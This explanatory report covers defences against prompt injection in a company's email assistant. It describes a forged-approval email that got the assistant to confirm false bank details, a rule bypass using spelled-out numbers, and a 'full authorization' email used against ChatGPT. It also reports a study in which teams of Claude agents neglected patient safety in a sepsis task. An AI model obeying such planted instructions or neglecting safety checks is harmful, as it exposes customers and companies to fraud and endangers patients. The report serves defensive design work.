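The assistant confirms the details in 18 of 50 replays. When staff remove the forged approval, it confirms them in none of 50 runs, so the true rate is below about 6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The forged approval is therefore the main cause.

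Staff have to decide what a correct reply would be before they can test a repair. They can't decide this from the text of an email alone, because a forged approval can contain the same words as a genuine one. Each test case therefore needs the sender's identity, the company's real correspondence with that sender and the correct action.

The company rents its model and cannot change the weights. Adding "do not trust quoted approvals" to the prompt would sometimes help, but an attacker could try another story. Staff decide that the assistant does not need to discuss changes of bank details. A rule on the mail server will send any mail containing an unfamiliar account number to the finance department instead of the assistant.

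They try the rule on a month of old mail, about 40,000 messages. It catches all 30 genuine requests to change bank details, but also 700 other mails, mostly from customers with an account number in their signature. Staff add those customers' verified numbers to the company's records, which cuts the false alarms to 90. The rule always gives the same result for a given mail, so one run per mail is enough.

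Next, they run the assistant's existing tests with the rule in place and read every negative flip. One customer's order number looks like an account number, so his question about a delivery now goes to finance. Staff correct the pattern and repeat the tests. A colleague attacks the repaired system and gets past the rule by spelling out the account number in words. Staff extend the rule to number words in the languages their customers use, but they keep the telephone check for wordings they haven't anticipated.

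They lift the temporary hold on replies about payments only after that. They send the provider a version of the attack without customer data and report that the attack succeeded in 18 of 50 runs. They also add the original mail and its variants to the tests for every future change of model or prompt. Even if the provider later reports a fix, the company keeps its rule, because the next update could bring the flaw back.

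## Choosing design principles for the whole system

The company will soon want other assistants, perhaps for invoices or job applications, and working out every control from scratch for each one would be wasteful. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their principles for designers in this position. In 2018 Papernot applied all of them to machine learning, including work factor and compromise recording. The table combines his judgements with results from 2025 and 2026. "Around the model" covers the tools, monitor and logs, and "inside" covers the network and its training.

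| Principle | Around the model | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Unchanged: refuse any action that no rule permits | Partial: withhold uncertain answers, though attackers can raise a model's confidence |
| Complete mediation | Unchanged: check every tool request | No counterpart: nothing controls which parts of a prompt influence an answer |
| Separation of privilege | Unchanged: require two approvals for a payment | Partial: let several models vote, though they share errors |
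| Open design | Unchanged: rely on secret keys, not a secret prompt | Partial: hiding the weights gives limited protection |
| Least common mechanism | Unchanged: keep each customer's session and notes apart | Partial: use a sturdier, costlier model for untrusted users |
| Least privilege | Altered: the right permissions change with the task | Partial: switch off an expert trained on sensitive data |
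| Economy of mechanism | Altered: keep the monitor small, however large the model | No counterpart: nobody can read a large network in full |
| Psychological acceptability | Altered: ask for few approvals, so that people read them | Partial: explain answers, though explanations can be wrong |
| Compromise recording | Altered: log what the model had read as well as what it did | Partial: trace an answer to training examples or internal activity |
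| Work factor | Altered: limit attempts, and measure the cost of attacks | No counterpart: no calculation like the one for password length |

Papernot was thinking mainly of classifiers, such as an insurer's model that sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model has to choose one of the three even when an applicant's records show only short-sightedness. Papernot suggested releasing an answer only if similar training examples agree on it. A company that rents a language model has no access to the training examples, but it can still check a reply before releasing it.

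Papernot also thought that machine learning might have one advantage over ordinary computing. Several models that vote can be safer than one, whereas a network of computers with different operating systems is usually harder to protect. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, so this seems optimistic for language models that learned from similar text. It is more plausible when each model learns from separate data. PATE, for example, divides sensitive records among many models and lets them vote, so a single record can change only one vote.

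PATE belongs to the one area where Papernot found a precise security guarantee for training itself. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a record makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An attacker who studies the model can therefore learn little about that record, whatever the method. If the company trained a model on its contracts with differential privacy, the guarantee would cover each record, but not terms that appear in hundreds of records. Papernot hoped for an equally exact definition of a model's resistance to attack. The formal policies of 2026 are exact, but they govern actions outside the model.

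### Treating the model like an employee

Zhu and colleagues predicted that attacks would come to resemble social engineering, and the prediction has held up well. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting, and includes a passing statement that the assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

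A filter would have to recognise this email as a lie, often without knowing what happened at the meeting. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a human in the same job would need. One such control in ChatGPT detects when a link would send information from the conversation to a third party, and either asks the user first or blocks the transfer.

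The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and the differences between a clerk and a model matter. An attacker can rent the same model a company uses and test thousands of emails on it, which he can't do with a clerk. If he finds one that works, it may work at every company using that model. A clerk who has been tricked usually remembers it, while a model needs retraining or a new prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that governance designed for people does not always transfer to agents. The comparison works best for controls such as a refund limit, which hold even when the clerk or model is completely fooled.

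### Organising a team of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested several controls borrowed from human organisations. They gave Claude models a program to write, either alone or as a team of one manager and eight programmers. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers told the models that the program should catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

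No agent could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

Teams of agents usually sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how capable the underlying model is or how it behaves alone.

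Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that gain remained after statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

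| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead was one programmer who was responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The lead helped mainly by getting the team to test and repair its work, while the specification seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Using the lead and the specification together was the most reliable remedy. Peer review, even when focused on safety, did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility.

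The adjustment does not prove the explanation, because something else could make a team both test more and treat more patients. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for the gap consistently in only one model. All the models were Claude models. Nobody tried to deceive them, so the experiment tests organisational controls against neglect but not against social engineering.

The successful remedy could be dangerous if there is an attacker, because a safety lead that can change any file has far more authority than the other agents, so a hidden instruction that reaches it can do more damage. If the company ever divides its mail assistant into a team of agents, it could let the lead stop a reply but not write or send one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited authority, and it might repair fewer faults.

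### Specialised models

A company can also give each model a narrow job. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for systems that offer outsiders a small number of well-specified services. Its example is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because SHA-256 does only one thing, cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and programmers widely use it in larger programs. A narrow job also makes it easier to work out the fewest permissions a component needs.

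El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that large general models are harder to defend. Differential privacy adds noise to every parameter, so a larger model needs more noise. Poisoned examples are hard to spot when a model has many parameters, because honest examples also lie far apart. Longer prompts give attackers more room for a jailbreak. Training data from across the internet are also hard to clean.

General models have a statistical advantage, however, that El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss under the name of Stein's paradox. Suppose somebody measures k unrelated quantities, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ². The obvious estimates are the measurements x₁ to xₖ themselves. But if k is at least 3, multiplying them all by

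1 − (k − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + xₖ²)

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values. For measurements of 2, 1 and 2 with σ² = 1, the factor is 8/9. Learning from all the data together can thus beat learning from each part alone, even when the parts seem to have nothing in common. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe. When a system pools everyone's data, a few fake accounts can influence the results for everyone.

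El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their case for specialised models on theory and earlier research, not on a comparison of specialised and general language models under attack. Recent general models have become more resistant to prompt injection in some tests, so more capable models are not necessarily easier to attack. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also define generality by the services a system offers, so a very large general model behind a narrow interface counts as specialised. Such a system would be easier to confine but would keep all the weaknesses they attribute to size.

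They concede that some jobs, including drafting emails, are extremely hard to specify. The mail company could still use a small model for a narrower job, such as recognising which of a dozen common questions a customer is asking. The British NCSC's *Machine learning principles* advises developers to try simple, interpretable methods first and to justify any extra complexity. It warns that a model with more capacity than its data require may memorise training examples, behave unreliably on more inputs and give attackers somewhere to hide malware.

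### Ordinary programs and necessary conditions

Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, reached a similar conclusion at the car-parts maker Denso. Car makers revise their requirements often, and suppliers have to find every change in documents of hundreds of pages. Asking a model to do the whole job at once produced omissions and inventions. Larger models made fewer mistakes but never eliminated them. The researchers settled on four principles:

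- Divide the work into small steps with defined inputs and outputs.
- Use ordinary algorithms wherever they do the job well.
- Make the remaining steps more reliable with methods from safety engineering, such as combining answers from different models.
- Check a model's output against necessary conditions, which every correct answer must meet.

The demonstration used two public versions of a car-industry standard. For each section of the new version, a model had to identify the related sections of the old one. It returned only their numbers, and an ordinary program fetched the text, so the model could not misquote it. Combining the choices of three open models raised recall, the share of related sections found, to 0.79.

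The check compares word use. If s measures how similar two sections' vocabulary is, a section that the model chose should resemble the new one more closely than randomly selected sections do:

s(new, chosen) > s(new, randomᵢ) for i = 1, …, K

The program rejected choices that failed at least 30 per cent of these comparisons. This raised precision, the share of chosen sections that were related, to 0.87, but slightly lowered recall, the share of related sections that were chosen. The fall in recall means that the program rejected some correct sections, which must have used quite different words. Failing the test is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that a section is unrelated.

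Another check, which is closer to a true necessary condition, requires the model to copy the passages that support each change it reports. A program then compares the copies with the originals. For design files, Cheng and colleagues run a compiler after each small edit and keep the last version that passed. One model repeatedly replaced a double colon with a full stop in its final output, which broke the file even though earlier checks had passed, but work could continue from the saved version.

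Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the checks do not remove all errors. The models they compared on the standard were fairly small, and no attacker was trying to get past the checks. But parts of the tools are already in industrial use, and the method suits a problem that the mail company's other controls failed to solve. When a stranger claims that a colleague promised free delivery, the assistant could be required to supply the colleague's exact words and the date of the message. A program would then look for that message in the company's own sent mail. This would catch a forged quotation but not a genuine promise that somebody later withdrew, so an employee would still have work to do.

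### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a designer can apply in minutes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

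An agent that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but is broader, because C includes any change of state as well as sending data out.

Meta applies it to an email assistant much like the company's:

| Properties kept | Restriction | Effect on a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Read mail only from trusted senders | It never reaches the agent |
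| A and C | No access to private data | There is nothing private to steal |
| A and B | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | The stolen data cannot get out |

An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could first do research on the internet and then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal files.

Meta supports the rule with reasoning and hypothetical cases, not measurements. Two properties can be enough for serious harm. An agent with only A and C could send a reply confirming false bank details, because this requires untrusted input and outgoing mail but no private data. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or cover less severe results, such as misinformation in an answer. A designer can also satisfy the rule in each session but break it across sessions. If an agent reads hostile mail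 in one session and saves its hidden instruction in a note, an agent with B and C can read the note in a later session and act on the instruction.

Supervision is also a weak point, because users may approve a warning without reading it. Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually do some of the supervising, but those agents would be learned filters and would have the faults that such filters have shown under attack.

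### Raising the attacker's costs

No design principle yet stops every attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Papernot points out that physical security has always had the same limit, so people accept locks that a burglar could defeat and balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from a theft.

If each attempt costs an attacker c and succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker will spend an average of c/p to succeed once. At 10 cents an attempt and one success in 1,000, that is $100. A filter that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts raises the average to $1,000. This will deter somebody who wants free delivery on one parcel, but not a competitor who would pay $50,000 for a contract. Designers also have to consider the attacker's cheapest way in. Papernot gives the example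 of CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out of websites. Making them harder for machines helps little when people will solve them for very little money.

Quick recovery makes attacks less profitable because they work for less time. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI trains language models to attack its browser agent. When these models find a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI retrains the agent to resist it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other defences.

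Attackers can automate their search too, and Papernot notes that whichever side commits first is generally at a disadvantage. A defender commits by releasing a model, while the attacker can still change his approach. Frequent retraining reduces that disadvantage, but each new model needs testing before release. Some losses are also permanent. The company can withdraw a promise of free delivery, but can't undo a competitor's having seen a contract. Making attacks harder and recovering quickly is therefore a reasonable main defence against mistakes that staff can reverse, but only a supplement for protecting secrets.

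### What governments advise

The NCSC's principles date from 2022 and cover machine learning in general. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the NCSC and two US agencies, covers AI agents. Neither document is legally binding.

| Subject | NCSC's principles | Joint guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Limit access to sensitive data, and put rule-based controls outside the model | Never grant broad access, separate agents' environments, and check permission at every request |
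| Specification | Document the model's inputs, outputs, limits and intended use, as for any component | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and beware of ambiguous goals |
| Replacement | Treat a retrained model as new, test it again, and keep the means to roll back | Review the privileges of third-party components before adding them |

The joint guidance uses a hypothetical support agent to show why permissions need to be checked repeatedly. The agent checks its permissions once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over a scheduling tool connected to it, and the agent keeps using the old approval to open customer accounts. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle bills and refunds, because nothing separates them.

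The NCSC departs from Saltzer and Schroeder on openness. It advises developers to limit what they publish about a model, since an attacker who knows which open model a service uses can practise attacks on the original. Papernot would reply that attackers can often build a substitute from a model's answers alone. The advice is compatible with open design as long as the company does not depend on the secret for its security. For example, it can decline to name its supplier while assuming that attackers will find out.

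The strictest advice in either document is to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, it would bar the mail assistant from handling contracts. The joint guidance also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is needed. If half of the incoming mail is about when an order will arrive, a tracking page might be safer than any assistant.

However, organisations cannot all apply the same standard. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. One worked on driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure. Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI has to match its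 containment, oversight and other safeguards, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates needless work.

### Two designs for the mail assistant

The principles lead to quite different systems, depending on which the company puts first. One design treats the assistant as a new customer-service clerk. A capable general model answers in its own words and, like a human clerk, can open any customer's file. The server allows one file per conversation, sends replies only to the address that wrote in, and holds any discount above $50. A learned filter screens each reply. Staff check a sample and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

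In the other design, each part has a narrow task. A small classifier reads each email and returns an order number and a category, which is either one of 12 question types or "other". It has no access to documents or outgoing mail. An ordinary program checks that the order belongs to the sender, looks up the answer and puts it into a fixed sentence. Mail in the "other" category goes to an employee.

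| Attack | Clerk design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to reveal another customer's contract | Works if it deceives both the assistant and the filter | Fails, because no automatic reply can contain a contract |
| False claim that a colleague promised free delivery | Works if the delivery costs less than $50 and the filter misses it | Reaches an employee, who may believe it |
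| Text meant to take over the customer's own assistant | May get into a reply | Fails, because the wording is fixed |
| Request from a customer's stolen email account | May reveal the whole file | Reveals the answers to the 12 questions |
| Flood of unusual mail | Raises the computing bill | Overloads the staff |

The narrow design protects secrets better and is easier to test and replace, since the classifier can give only 13 kinds of answer plus an order number. But it cannot handle a complaint, a two-part question or a customer who needs an explanation. If the 12 types cover 60 per cent of 2,000 emails a day, employees have to answer the other 800, whereas the clerk design might leave them 100.

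The company could use the narrow design for automatic replies and let a general model draft the other 800 for employees to send. That model would read untrusted mail and private files but could not send anything, which satisfies the Rule of Two. Human approval would again be the weak point. A program could compare each draft with the company's records and mark every price, date and promise it cannot find there, so that employees look at those first.

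Staff can then reduce the 800 gradually. When the same question keeps appearing among the drafts, and a program can look up and check the answer, they add it as the thirteenth type. Questions about delivery dates will qualify early, while requests to change the terms of a contract may never do so. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports similar advice from the Australian Signals Directorate to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow.
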